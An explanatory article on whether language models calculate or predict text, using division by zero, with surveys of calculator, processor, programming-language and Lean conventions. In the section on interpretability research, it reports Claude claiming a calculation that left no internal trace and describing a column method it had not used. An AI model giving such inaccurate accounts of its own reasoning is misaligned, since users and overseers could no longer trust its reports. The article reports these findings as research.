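# Do large language models compute arithmetic or predict likely text? Division by zero as a test case

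## Next-token prediction and why division by zero has no answer

Division by zero, as in 7 ÷ 0, has no value in ordinary arithmetic. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A pocket calculator usually shows "Error" when someone enters 7 ÷ 0, while a chatbot may well reply that the result is "undefined".

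Both replies are right and mean much the same thing, but they need not come from the same kind of process. Engineers designed the calculator to handle a zero divisor in a definite way, whereas the language model's behaviour comes from its training and didn't require anyone to write a rule about zero. The model may work out that the divisor is zero and that no number fits, or it may produce "undefined" because that word so often follows "7 divided by 0 is" in its training text.

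Researchers have studied arithmetic in language models closely, but mostly with problems that have answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), for instance, defines division in its benchmark only for nonzero divisors. Applying a finding about 36 + 59 to 7 ÷ 0 therefore requires an argument, and sometimes that argument is weak.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single digits or groups of digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". After "7 ÷ 0 =", the candidates include "undefined", "Error", "∞" and all the digits. The program running the model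 picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(X₁, …, X_K) = p(X₁) × p(X₂ | X₁) × … × p(X_K | X₁, …, X_K₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, so that real text receives a high probability. The usual measure of error, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out formally, adds up −log p over all the tokens in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the error, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a web page containing "7 ÷ 0 = 0" pushes the weights towards "0", just as a textbook pushes them towards "undefined".

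Next-token prediction refers to both this training task and the way a finished model generates a reply, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes the two. During training, the model always receives the real text up to the current token. When it generates a reply, it receives its own earlier output, so a wrong digit stays in the text and later tokens build on it. Developers also train chatbots further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, in a second stage called posttraining. This stage may also partly explain why a chatbot answers "undefined".

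Almost all of these models are transformers, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the combination of transformer and next-token prediction as remarkably consistent across the major ones. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the relevant tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, uses the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for 8,347 × 291, and any computation needed for the next token has to fit within those layers.

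How much of an answer a model must work out in one forward pass depends partly on how its developers split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models have one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) give the example of 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens must work out all of 578 in one pass, while a model with one-digit tokens has three passes and needs to work out only one digit in each.

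To test how much this matters, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. They separately varied whether the question and the answer used one-digit or whole-number tokens. Among the most accurate versions of each design, models with one-digit tokens in both got every test sum right, and models with whole-number tokens in both got 85 per cent right. Both mixed designs scored near 99 per cent, which does not quite fit the claim that the answer's tokens make most of the difference. Measurements inside the models support that claim better. At the "=" sign, the researchers could read only the units digit from the internal state of models that wrote one digit at a time, but by the last layer they could read all three digits from models that wrote the whole number at once.

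These were additions, but 7 ÷ 0 puts a similar demand on a model. If the model replies without preamble, it has a single forward pass to determine whether the reply begins with a digit or a word such as "undefined".

A chain of thought lets a model spend many passes on one problem. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step joins the text that later passes read. In 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12), for example, the divisor is zero, but this is clear only after working out the bracket. A model that writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 12 = 0" has reduced the problem to 7 ÷ 0.

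The written steps can mislead, though. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to trace the computations inside its model Claude. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step that matched the one it wrote, taking the square root of 64. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

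### The training task does not settle the mechanism

A model's training objective does not completely describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model learned to predict text, its answer of "undefined" can only be a prediction of text. This inference also ignores posttraining, which optimises models for things other than likely text.

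Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the second point with an analogy. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about offspring. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reaches a similar conclusion using David Marr's 1982 distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical system that carries out the procedure. "It predicts the next token" describes the problem, so the procedure could still be almost anything that predicts well.

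Some experimental evidence supports this. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models trained to keep track of successive rearrangements of three objects. The models learned one of two mechanisms, and the researchers could steer them towards either one by giving them a different preparatory task. On some artificial tasks, models learn only what they need to predict the next token, much like the digit-by-digit adders above, but *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) points to a growing body of work in which they learn much more.

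Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths, one that computes a rough size for the sum and another that works out its last digit. The two combine to give 95. The researchers found neither a memorised table of sums nor the column method that children learn at school. Yet when they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as in the column method. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from what people write about it, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. If so, a chatbot's fluent explanation of why 7 ÷ 0 is undefined is poor evidence of how it arrived at that answer.

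The training task alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is thinking or doing "mere prediction". The Astral Codex Ten essay describes what prediction builds inside a model as "good, normal thinking", but the analogy with evolution doesn't support a claim that strong, because the same training task could also produce shallow mechanisms. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, and many sceptics hold that they succeed mainly on problems similar to those in their training data.

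Memorisation, the sceptics' explanation, could easily account for correct answers about division by zero. A table of sums for every pair of numbers between 0 and 999 would need a million entries, which is a lot for a model to store. But only ten single digits can be put over zero, nine of those cases have the same stock answer, and teachers and programmers often write about the subject. A model could memorise all ten answers and be right about 7 ÷ 0 without doing anything that resembles division.

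### Why no number fits

Division undoes multiplication. For example, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 because 4 × 3 = 12. In *Logical Models of Mathematical Texts*, Bergstra and Tucker (2024) state that, for numbers a, b and c, a ÷ b = c if and only if c is the unique number for which b × c = a.

Suppose 7 ÷ 0 had a value c. Then 0 × c would have to equal 7. But zero times any number is 0, so 7 would equal 0, which is false. The same argument shows that a ÷ 0 has no value for any nonzero a.

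0 ÷ 0 also has no value, but because too many numbers fit the definition. Every number c satisfies 0 × c = 0, including 1, 5 and −300, and the definition requires a unique one. Bergstra and Tucker regard leaving 0 ÷ 0 undefined as a design choice. Every positive number has two square roots, and mathematicians chose one of them as the "principal" root. They could similarly have chosen 0 as the principal quotient of 0 and 0, but by convention they did not. Such a choice would not help with 7 ÷ 0, because no number c satisfies 0 × c = 7.

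People who agree that 1 ÷ 0 has no value describe it in different ways, and both a chatbot's "undefined" and a teacher's "you can't do that" are accepted descriptions. *Inversive Meadows and Divisive Meadows* (2009) distinguishes three common views. Some mathematicians hold that 1 ÷ 0 is meaningless because nobody can divide 1 by 0. Others reject the expression because nobody doing mathematics intends to divide by zero. Theoretical computer scientists generally allow the expression and give it the meaning "undefined", because division is a partial function, which has no result for some inputs.

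The most popular wrong answer is infinity. It has a real pattern behind it:

- 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10
- 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100
- 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000

When 1 is divided by a positive number that shrinks towards zero, the result grows without bound, but if the divisor approaches zero from below, the result heads towards minus infinity. For example, 1 ÷ −0.01 is −100 and 1 ÷ −0.001 is −1,000. The pattern therefore does not give a single value for 1 ÷ 0. Infinity is also not an ordinary number, as the definition requires c to be. Mathematicians and engineers have built systems in which 1 ÷ 0 has a value, but those systems change the rules.

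In *Why Dividing by Zero Is a Terrible Idea*, Steckles describes discussing division by zero on BBC radio after a parent complained that their nine-year-old had learned at school that 1 ÷ 0 is 0. Steckles said that the result is undefined, and listeners wrote in to insist that it was obviously infinity.

Their letters are a small sample of what people write about division by zero, and language models learn from such writing. It contains "undefined", "infinity", "0" and "Error", so the most likely continuation may not be the correct one. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) class x ÷ 0 among questions that the rules themselves make impossible. They found that models sometimes answer such questions as though they had a value.

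### A false proof that 1 = 2

Mathematicians have a practical reason for leaving division by zero undefined. If it slips into a proof unnoticed even once, the proof can reach any conclusion. Spencer's *1=2* gives a well-known demonstration in eight lines.

1. Let a = b.
2. Then a² = ab.
3. Add a² to both sides: a² + a² = a² + ab.
4. So 2a² = a² + ab.
5. Subtract 2ab from both sides: 2a² − 2ab = a² + ab − 2ab.
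6. So 2a² − 2ab = a² − ab.
7. That is, 2(a² − ab) = 1(a² − ab).
8. Cancel a² − ab from both sides: 2 = 1. **This line divides by zero.**

Cancelling a quantity means dividing both sides by it, as the University of Toronto Mathematics Network explains. Line 1 makes a² − ab equal to zero, so cancelling it means dividing by zero. If a = b = 3, line 7 becomes 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, which is true, but the proof fails at line 8, which is 2 = 1.

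No zero appears on the page, so a reader who checks only for "÷ 0" will miss the error in line 8. To catch it, the reader must connect the cancelled quantity to an assumption made seven lines earlier. School exercises seldom require this, since a teacher can make sure that no divisor is zero. But in computing, according to *On Ambiguity* (2026), a division may come up when there is no way to know beforehand whether the divisor is zero.

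Bergstra and Tucker proved that no algorithm can decide, for every text in a small language of arithmetical statements with variables, whether the text follows the usual conventions about division by zero. The result does not apply to 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12), which contains only numbers. Calculating the divisor is enough to show that this expression divides by zero.

### Which process, and what would reveal it

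A language model could use any of three kinds of process to answer that 7 ÷ 0 is undefined. It could use lookup, retrieving a stored pairing of question and answer. It could use a heuristic, a partial rule such as "a ÷ sign followed by 0 goes with 'undefined'". Or it could use an algorithm that works out the divisor, however it is written, and checks whether it is zero.

All three mechanisms give the same output for 7 ÷ 0, so that problem can't distinguish them, but similar problems can. A crude version of the heuristic would wrongly call 7 ÷ 0.5 undefined because the divisor starts with a 0, when the answer is 14. Neither the heuristic nor a stored pairing for 7 ÷ 0 would help with 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12), where the divisor has to be calculated. A model that only associated such brackets with trick questions would get 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 11) wrong, since the answer is 7. A model might also combine calculation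 and recall, by working out that the bracket is zero and then retrieving the rule that division by zero is undefined. Most people do the same, having learned the rule once and never derived it again.

A model could get every such sum right for the wrong reasons, and Millière and Buckner recommend also looking inside it. A probe tests whether information such as "the divisor is zero" can be read from the model's internal state. An intervention changes that state to see whether the output changes too. In one intervention, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit" inside Claude before it wrote the second line of a couplet, and the line ended in "habit" instead. The corresponding experiment for division would alter whatever represents the zero in 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12), leave the text unchanged, and test whether the model's answer changed from "undefined" to a number.

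## How calculators, processors and programming languages treat a zero divisor

The designers of a conventional machine either decided beforehand how it should handle a zero divisor or made no provision for one, in which case it runs its normal division procedure. Either way, the machine does not determine that 7 ÷ 0 has no value. Many of these design decisions are documented, along with the reasons for them.

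### Division by repeated subtraction

The simplest way to divide whole numbers is to subtract the divisor again and again and count the subtractions. For 12 ÷ 4, the steps are 12 − 4 = 8, 8 − 4 = 4 and 4 − 4 = 0. That is three subtractions, so the answer is 3. If the divisor does not fit exactly, the procedure stops once the amount left is smaller than the divisor. For 7 ÷ 2, the amounts left are 5, 3 and 1, which gives 3 with a remainder of 1. In the programming language Python, the whole procedure takes a few lines:

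```python
def divide(a, b):
    count = 0
    while a >= b:
        a = a - b
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

When b is positive, each pass makes a smaller, so a must eventually drop below b and end the loop. For 7 ÷ 0, the first pass computes 7 − 0 = 7. Since 7 is still at least 0, the second pass does the same, and so does every later one. The count goes up for ever and the function never returns an answer. The same happens for 0 ÷ 0. The procedure is correct for every positive divisor, but it doesn't check whether the divisor is zero.

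Mechanical calculators used gears to divide by repeated subtraction. According to The Museum of HP Calculators' *Motor Driven Mechanical Calculators*, motor-driven models were common on engineers' desks by the 1940s. They saved time by starting with the leftmost digits, as in long division. To divide 96 by 4, a machine subtracted 4 from the 9 twice, leaving 16, and its counter showed a 2 in the tens column. The carriage then moved one place and the machine subtracted 4 from 16 four times, giving a quotient of 24 after six subtractions instead of 24. Wolff describes how most machines subtracted in each column until the result fell below zero, reversed to correct this "overdraft", and then shifted the carriage. If the divisor is zero, the result never falls below zero, so the machine keeps subtracting and the carriage never shifts.

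In the patent *Calculating machine*, assigned to the Marchant Calculating Machine Company, Avery (1942) notes that if an operator starts a division without entering a divisor, the machine "will continue to operate indefinitely because no subtraction will take place". Avery's remedy was a stop key. One press stopped the machine after it finished the current digit of the quotient, and a second press stopped it at once. With a zero divisor, the machine would never finish a digit, so the operator would presumably have needed the second press.

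The manual for Monroe's 770, a desk calculator with a display, still warned that a zero divisor would make it "run continuously", "as in any desk calculator". It listed the two keys to press before restarting the problem. Operators of these machines had to notice that something was wrong.

### The same division, many results

A pocket calculator shows "Error" because of a special-case check, an explicit test for an input that the normal procedure cannot handle. It then usually waits for the user to press a clear key. Bergstra and Tucker describe this error flag as the common convention for school calculators. They also point out that a computer operation has to return something for every input, so a designer can't leave 7 ÷ 0 undefined, as a mathematician can.

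Designers have chosen very different things to return:

| Where the division runs | 7 ÷ 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Error | Error |
| x86 processor, whole numbers | exception | exception |
| 64-bit Arm processor, whole numbers | 0 | 0 |
| RISC-V processor, whole numbers | every binary digit set to 1 | every binary digit set to 1 |
| IEEE 754 floating point | +∞ and a flag | NaN and a flag |
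| Python | ZeroDivisionError | ZeroDivisionError |
| JavaScript | Infinity | NaN |
| Lean, a proof assistant | 0 | 0 |

"Infinity" is therefore a wrong answer in a school exercise but a correct one to a question about JavaScript. To answer correctly, a language model has to identify which convention the question uses.

### Three processors

Intel's and AMD's processors for personal computers use the x86 design. According to the reference page *DIV — Unsigned Divide*, their division instruction first tests whether the divisor is zero. If it is, the processor raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. Intel's manual chapter *Interrupt and Exception Handling* specifies that this happens before the division executes, so the program's data stay unchanged. The operating system normally shuts the program down unless the program handles the exception.

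The processor raises the same exception when a quotient is too large for the space available. In the smallest version of the instruction, the quotient can be at most 255, so 600 ÷ 2 causes a "divide error" just as 600 ÷ 0 does. The exception means that the processor can't deliver a result, whether or not the quotient is defined.

Arm's processors, which run most mobile phones, return zero when an unsigned integer is divided by zero, and the program continues. *Unsigned divide* (Arm, 2026) gives the rule as "if divisor == 0 then result = 0". *Divide and Conquer* (Shore, 2014) explains that on two other families of Arm processors, a programmer could change a setting to get an exception instead.

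The difference affects software moved from one processor to another. The Haskell bug report *AArch64 : divbyzero test fails* describes a test that divides 5 by 0, which should cause an error in Haskell. On a 64-bit Arm processor, the test printed "0" and ended without an error. The report concluded that Haskell would need extra code to check for a zero divisor, because the processor would not signal one.

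For integer division by zero, RISC-V, an open processor design, returns a number with every binary digit set to 1. As a 64-bit unsigned number, this is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest value that fits. According to RISC-V's *"M" Extension for Integer Multiplication and Division*, the designers considered raising an exception, but it would have been the only one in the standard design that arithmetic could trigger. A language that needs an error can add a single test after each division, with little loss of speed. The designers also describe all 1s as the natural output of a simple dividing circuit.

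Such a circuit does long division in binary, with a fixed number of steps. At each step it brings down one digit, tests whether the divisor fits into the current remainder, and writes a 1 if it does and a 0 if it doesn't. With four-digit numbers, 7 ÷ 2 gives 0011, which is 3. Zero always fits, so 7 ÷ 0 gives 1111, which is 15. That result depends only on the number of digits. The circuit stops after four steps, whereas the mechanical calculator kept subtracting because its procedure had no limit on the number of steps.

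### Checks, exceptions and special values

Programmers have three main ways to deal with a zero divisor. They can test for it before dividing, as in this Python code:

```python
if b == 0:
    print("The quotient is undefined")
else:
    print(a / b)
```

A program can test whether the divisor is zero and skip the division if it is. This works in any language, but the programmer has to remember to include the test wherever the divisor might be zero.

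The second way is to attempt the division and let it raise an exception:

```python
try:
    print(a / b)
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("The quotient is undefined")
```

If b is zero, Python stops the division and jumps to the last line. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop with an error message. An exception is therefore hard to overlook, but one bad entry can halt a long calculation.

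The third way is to let the division return a special value, which later steps then use. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, does this:

```javascript
let x = 7 / 0;    // Infinity
let y = x + 1;    // Infinity
let z = 1 / x;    // 0
let n = 0 / 0;    // NaN
let m = n + 1;    // NaN
```

These values come from IEEE 754, a standard first published in 1985 that nearly all processors follow for floating-point numbers. Floating point stores very large, very small and fractional numbers using a limited number of binary digits. By default, dividing a nonzero number by zero gives infinity and sets a "divide by zero" flag, which a program can inspect later. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN, short for "not a number", and sets a separate flag for an invalid operation. These events are called exceptions in the standard too, but they do not interrupt the program unless a programmer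 arranges for them to.

IEEE 754 also has two zeros, +0 and −0. Dividing 1 by +0 gives +∞, and dividing 1 by −0 gives −∞. A negative result too small to store can become −0, which keeps the result's sign. This partly answers the objection that infinity would need a different sign on each side of zero. The drawback is that two divisors that compare as equal can give different quotients.

Treating 1 ÷ 0 as infinity sometimes leads to the correct answer. Two electrical resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of 1 ÷ (1/R₁ + 1/R₂). If R₁ is 0 and R₂ is 5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (∞ + 0.2), which is 0. This is correct because all the current can flow through the path without resistance. But if the zero was a typing error, the final 0 looks like any other result, and only the flag shows that a division by zero occurred. NaN usually persists, since nearly all further arithmetic on it gives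 NaN again. It is also not equal to itself, so in JavaScript the test `n === n` is false when `n` is NaN.

Python runs on the same processors as JavaScript and uses the same floating-point format, but its designers chose to raise ZeroDivisionError for 7.0 / 0.0 as well as for 7 / 0. The Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, has a special-case check that raises the exception before the hardware can divide by zero and return infinity. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, instead returns infinity with a warning.

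Some designers have preferred to return zero. In Pony, a small programming language, dividing a whole number by zero gives 0, according to *Divide by Zero* in the official tutorial. Pony also offers a second division operator for programmers who want to handle the failure themselves. Wayne (2018), in *1/0 = 0*, understood returning zero as a "lesser evil". Pony makes programmers deal with every operation that might fail, and would otherwise have required this for ordinary division. However, a program can't distinguish this zero from the correct result of 0 ÷ 7, a drawback that infinity doesn't have.

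### When the stored divisor is not the real one

All of these methods depend on the number the machine has stored, which may differ from the one the programmer intended. In 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3), the divisor works out to zero, so the quotient is undefined. Python and JavaScript both return about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ because the divisor they store is slightly above zero.

The cause is rounding. Both languages normally store fractions in double precision, an IEEE 754 format with 53 significant binary digits. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal form, so the machine stores the nearest numbers the format can represent.

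1. The stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large.
2. Their sum falls exactly halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the format. The rounding rule picks the upper one, about 0.30000000000000004.
3. The stored version of 0.3 is the lower neighbour, just under 0.3.
4. Subtracting it leaves the gap between the two, which is 2⁻⁵⁴ or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.
5. Dividing 1 by 2⁻⁵⁴ gives 2⁵⁴, which is 18,014,398,509,481,984.

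A check for zero before the division would not catch this, since 2⁻⁵⁴ is not zero. Reordering the divisor as 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 changes the result to about −3.6 × 10¹⁶. The divisor 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.75 is exactly zero because all three numbers have short binary forms, so Python raises its exception.

Rounding can also turn a nonzero divisor into zero. The product 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for double precision, so the machine stores 0, and dividing by it raises ZeroDivisionError in Python. The opposite error occurs when a divisor that should be zero is stored as a tiny nonzero number. Programmers can avoid that error by using decimal arithmetic, in which 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is exactly 0, or by treating any divisor very close to zero as suspect.

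A language model asked about 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3) should answer "undefined" if the question is about mathematics, but not if the question is what Python would print.

### The USS Yorktown

The best-known failure attributed to a division by zero occurred on 21 September 1997, when the computer network on the cruiser USS Yorktown failed and the ship lost control of its propulsion for nearly three hours. The US Navy was using the ship to test its Smart Ship programme, which aimed to reduce the crew's workload with a network of personal computers running Microsoft's Windows NT.

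Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) describes a Navy memorandum on the incident. An administrator had entered a zero in a data field of a database program. According to the memorandum, the computers could not divide by zero, and the database then overflowed and crashed every console on the network. The article also quotes an engineer, Anthony DiGiorgio, who said the failure "was not as simple as reported" and argued that the data a computer processes should not normally be able to crash it.

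The Navy's chief information officer opened an inquiry in 1998. Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) reported that officials were by then describing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold. That November, Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998) reported the Navy's view that the cause was human error, not Windows NT. A petty officer had entered the zero while calibrating a fuel valve. A month later, the control system's manufacturer, Canadian Aviation Electronics, said in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) that newer versions of its software would have prevented the overload.

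According to the accounts, someone entered a zero and the network crashed, but it is unclear how the first led to the second. A division by zero does not ordinarily cause a buffer overflow, and an exception in one program need not stop every other computer on a network, so something else must also have been wrong. The manufacturer's statement suggests that the software version on the Yorktown lacked adequate protection against a zero, although the manufacturer had an interest in promoting its newer software. If so, "human error" is at best a partial explanation, because people often mistype numbers and a check on the data field could have rejected the zero.

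### Why proof assistants set x ÷ 0 to 0

In Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants (programs that check every step of a mathematical proof), 7 ÷ 0 = 0. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains, so 7 ÷ 0 must have a value. Mathematicians who use Lean call this kind of filler a "junk" value.

For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean's *Init.Data.Nat.Div.Basic* gives this rule for division:

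x / y = if 0 < y and y ≤ x, then (x − y) / y + 1, else 0

This rule divides by repeated subtraction, but first checks that the divisor is greater than zero. For 7 / 2, it subtracts 2 three times, adding 1 to the count each time, until 1 is left and the second condition fails. For 7 / 0, the condition 0 < y fails immediately and the result is 0. Without that condition, the rule would subtract 0 forever, like the mechanical calculators.

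Defining 1 ÷ 0 as 0 does not lead to a contradiction in Lean, because the theorem that (a ÷ b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero. Multiplying both sides of 1 ÷ 0 = 0 by 0 gives (1 ÷ 0) × 0 = 0. Replacing the left side with 1 would give 1 = 0, but Lean requires a proof that the divisor is nonzero before the theorem can be used to do this. The equation therefore reduces only to 0 = 0. The false proof that 1 = 2 fails for the same reason, at the line that cancels a² − ab.

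Wayne explains the underlying point using inverses. Ordinary division by b means multiplying by the inverse of b, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by b. Zero has no inverse, and setting 1 ÷ 0 = 0 does not create one. Lean's division multiplies a by the inverse of b when b is nonzero, as ordinary division does, and returns 0 when b = 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, adds that a theorem that doesn't mention division is safe, because defining a new function can't make false statements about other things provable.

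Defining x ÷ 0 as 0 is convenient because some laws then need no exception for zero. Paulson gives the example (x + y) ÷ z = x ÷ z + y ÷ z, which holds for every z, since both sides are 0 when z is 0. The law x ÷ x = 1 still requires x to be nonzero. Earlier versions of Lean required a proof that each divisor was nonzero, according to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025). That caused trouble whenever someone replaced a divisor with an equal expression, because the attached proof was about the old one. Even 1 ÷ (2/3 + 4/5) would need three proofs, one for each division.

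Some users dislike the convention. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Boldt (2025) asked whether a hidden division by zero might slip into a complicated proof. Experienced users replied that Lean would not accept an invalid proof, but conceded that a theorem might not mean what it appears to mean. In *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, Inoue (2025) asked why Lean does not report an error. Niels Voss, a participant in that discussion, called 1 ÷ 0 = 0 an acceptable trade-off because proof assistants still handle functions with missing values awkwardly. Wayne defends the convention as mathematics but prefers that ordinary programs report an error.

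Boldt's worry about meaning had already come up in practice. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the Riemann zeta function to Lean's mathematical library. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean's convention for 1 ÷ 0 gave it one. Two mathematicians noticed the problem after Loeffler had announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the function equals zero. If the accidental value at s = 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false and would not have expressed the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll calculated that the value was (γ − log 4π)/2, or roughly −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577, so the statement was sound. The version now in the library excludes s = 1 anyway.

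## What computing would mean, and what a transformer can compute in theory

Engineers can explain why a machine reports an error for 7 ÷ 0 by pointing to a line in its manual or a test in its circuit. Nobody wrote such a rule for a language model, so they can't explain its answer the same way. Whether the model calculates depends partly on what counts as calculating, and people who disagree about the models often disagree about this definition too.

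### Lookup, heuristics and algorithms

Lookup can answer 36 + 59 only if that exact question is stored with its answer, 95, and that stored answer doesn't help with 36 + 58. A heuristic such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5" only narrows down the answer. An algorithm, such as the column method taught in school, gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including new ones.

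These categories overlap. Column addition is an algorithm that works for numbers of any length, but it relies on a memorized table of the hundred single-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. Heuristics can also combine into an algorithm. If one rule gives the last digit of a sum and another estimates the sum to within 4, only one number fits both. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used roughly this pair of rules to add 36 and 59. For ten-digit numbers, though, the estimate would have to be within 4 of a total in the billions, which is about as hard as doing the sum. The same two rules can therefore be an algorithm for small numbers and only a heuristic for large ones, so any claim that a model "has an algorithm" should include the range of numbers for which it holds.

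All of this is consistent with saying that the model predicts text. Suppose a programmer writes a program to guess the next character in an arithmetic textbook. When the text reads "8,347 × 291 =", the program multiplies the numbers, gets 2,428,977 and assigns "2" a high probability. This program predicts text by computing. A simpler program could instead count which digits most often follow an equals sign, and it would also be a next-character predictor.

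### The sceptical argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical position its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that training gives a model no access to meaning because the text contains only forms. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, and that readers supply whatever meaning the output seems to have. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on those clues.

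Even if this is right about meaning, it doesn't settle much about arithmetic. Long division is a procedure for manipulating written digits, and a pocket calculator has no access to the meaning of "7" either. Anyone who accepts that calculators compute can't use the absence of meaning to show that language models don't. The claim that models work "haphazardly" does bear on arithmetic, because it is about mechanism, but the premises about form and meaning give it little support. The experiments with accidental clues are more relevant, because a model could likewise rely on a clue such as the characters "÷ 0".

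*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. MathGLM got 85.16 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43 per cent for the ChatGPT of the time and the 100 per cent that Marcus expects of any calculator. Its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model was "generalizing by similarity", doing well on problems close to its training examples without learning an algorithm for multiplication.

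Mistakes don't quite prove that a model isn't computing, though people still commonly draw that inference from these old figures. Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes 25 single-digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. A person who follows the algorithm throughout, gets each product right 99 per cent of the time and makes no other mistakes will get the five-digit problem right 78 per cent of the time and the ten-digit one only 37 per cent.

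In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) expect a model that has acquired a rule to get worse gradually on longer inputs, if it gets worse at all, whereas a model that has learned regularities of its training examples may fail abruptly outside them. In their addition experiments, models were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training and collapsed beyond that length. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range but did not prevent the collapse. This supports Marcus, at least for those models, but it isn't conclusive, because success on longer numbers also depends heavily on how a model represents the position of each digit. A model could have a sound method of adding digits and still fail to identify which digits to add.

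### The reply, and a count of the possible sums

The usual reply to the sceptics is that accurate prediction sometimes requires calculation. It has four steps:

1. Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text that actually comes next.
2. After a sum in that text, the correct digits usually come next.
3. There are far too many possible sums for a model to store them all.
4. So a model that reliably predicts the answers to new sums must be working them out.

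The description of training is uncontroversial. It is also plausible that most written sums are correct, though less so for division by zero, where people write "infinity" and "0" as well as "undefined".

A large language model could store only a tiny fraction of the sums of two ten-digit numbers. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and each sum takes about 34 bits to record. If the model stored only answers, without any way to find them, it would have room for about one pair in 170 million. Treating a + b and b + a as the same sum only doubles that share. A tester who picked 100 pairs at random would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of picking any pair whose answer was stored.

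Broad success on random pairs therefore rules out pure lookup. The pairs have to be random because the sums people write down are a small, repetitive selection that a model could memorize. The count does not rule out heuristics, so "working them out" in the last step has to include using a collection of partial rules.

The reply also applies only to a model that predicts new sums well, and it doesn't establish that training will produce one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. Neural networks tend to favour compact descriptions of their data as they learn, and an algorithm describes addition far more compactly than a list of sums does. The paper also cites suggestive evidence that algorithmic methods gradually replace memorised answers as some networks start to generalise.

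### Why 7 ÷ 0 is a weak test

The counting argument does not apply to 7 ÷ 0, because a model can memorise the single rule "anything ÷ 0 is undefined" as easily as the capital of France. That rule covers every numerator, including all 9 billion ten-digit numbers.

Recalling a rule about division by zero doesn't by itself show that a language model isn't computing. A calculator handles the case with a simple check that derives nothing from the definition of division, and no one concludes from this that the calculator doesn't compute. Most people also recall the rule instead of deriving it.

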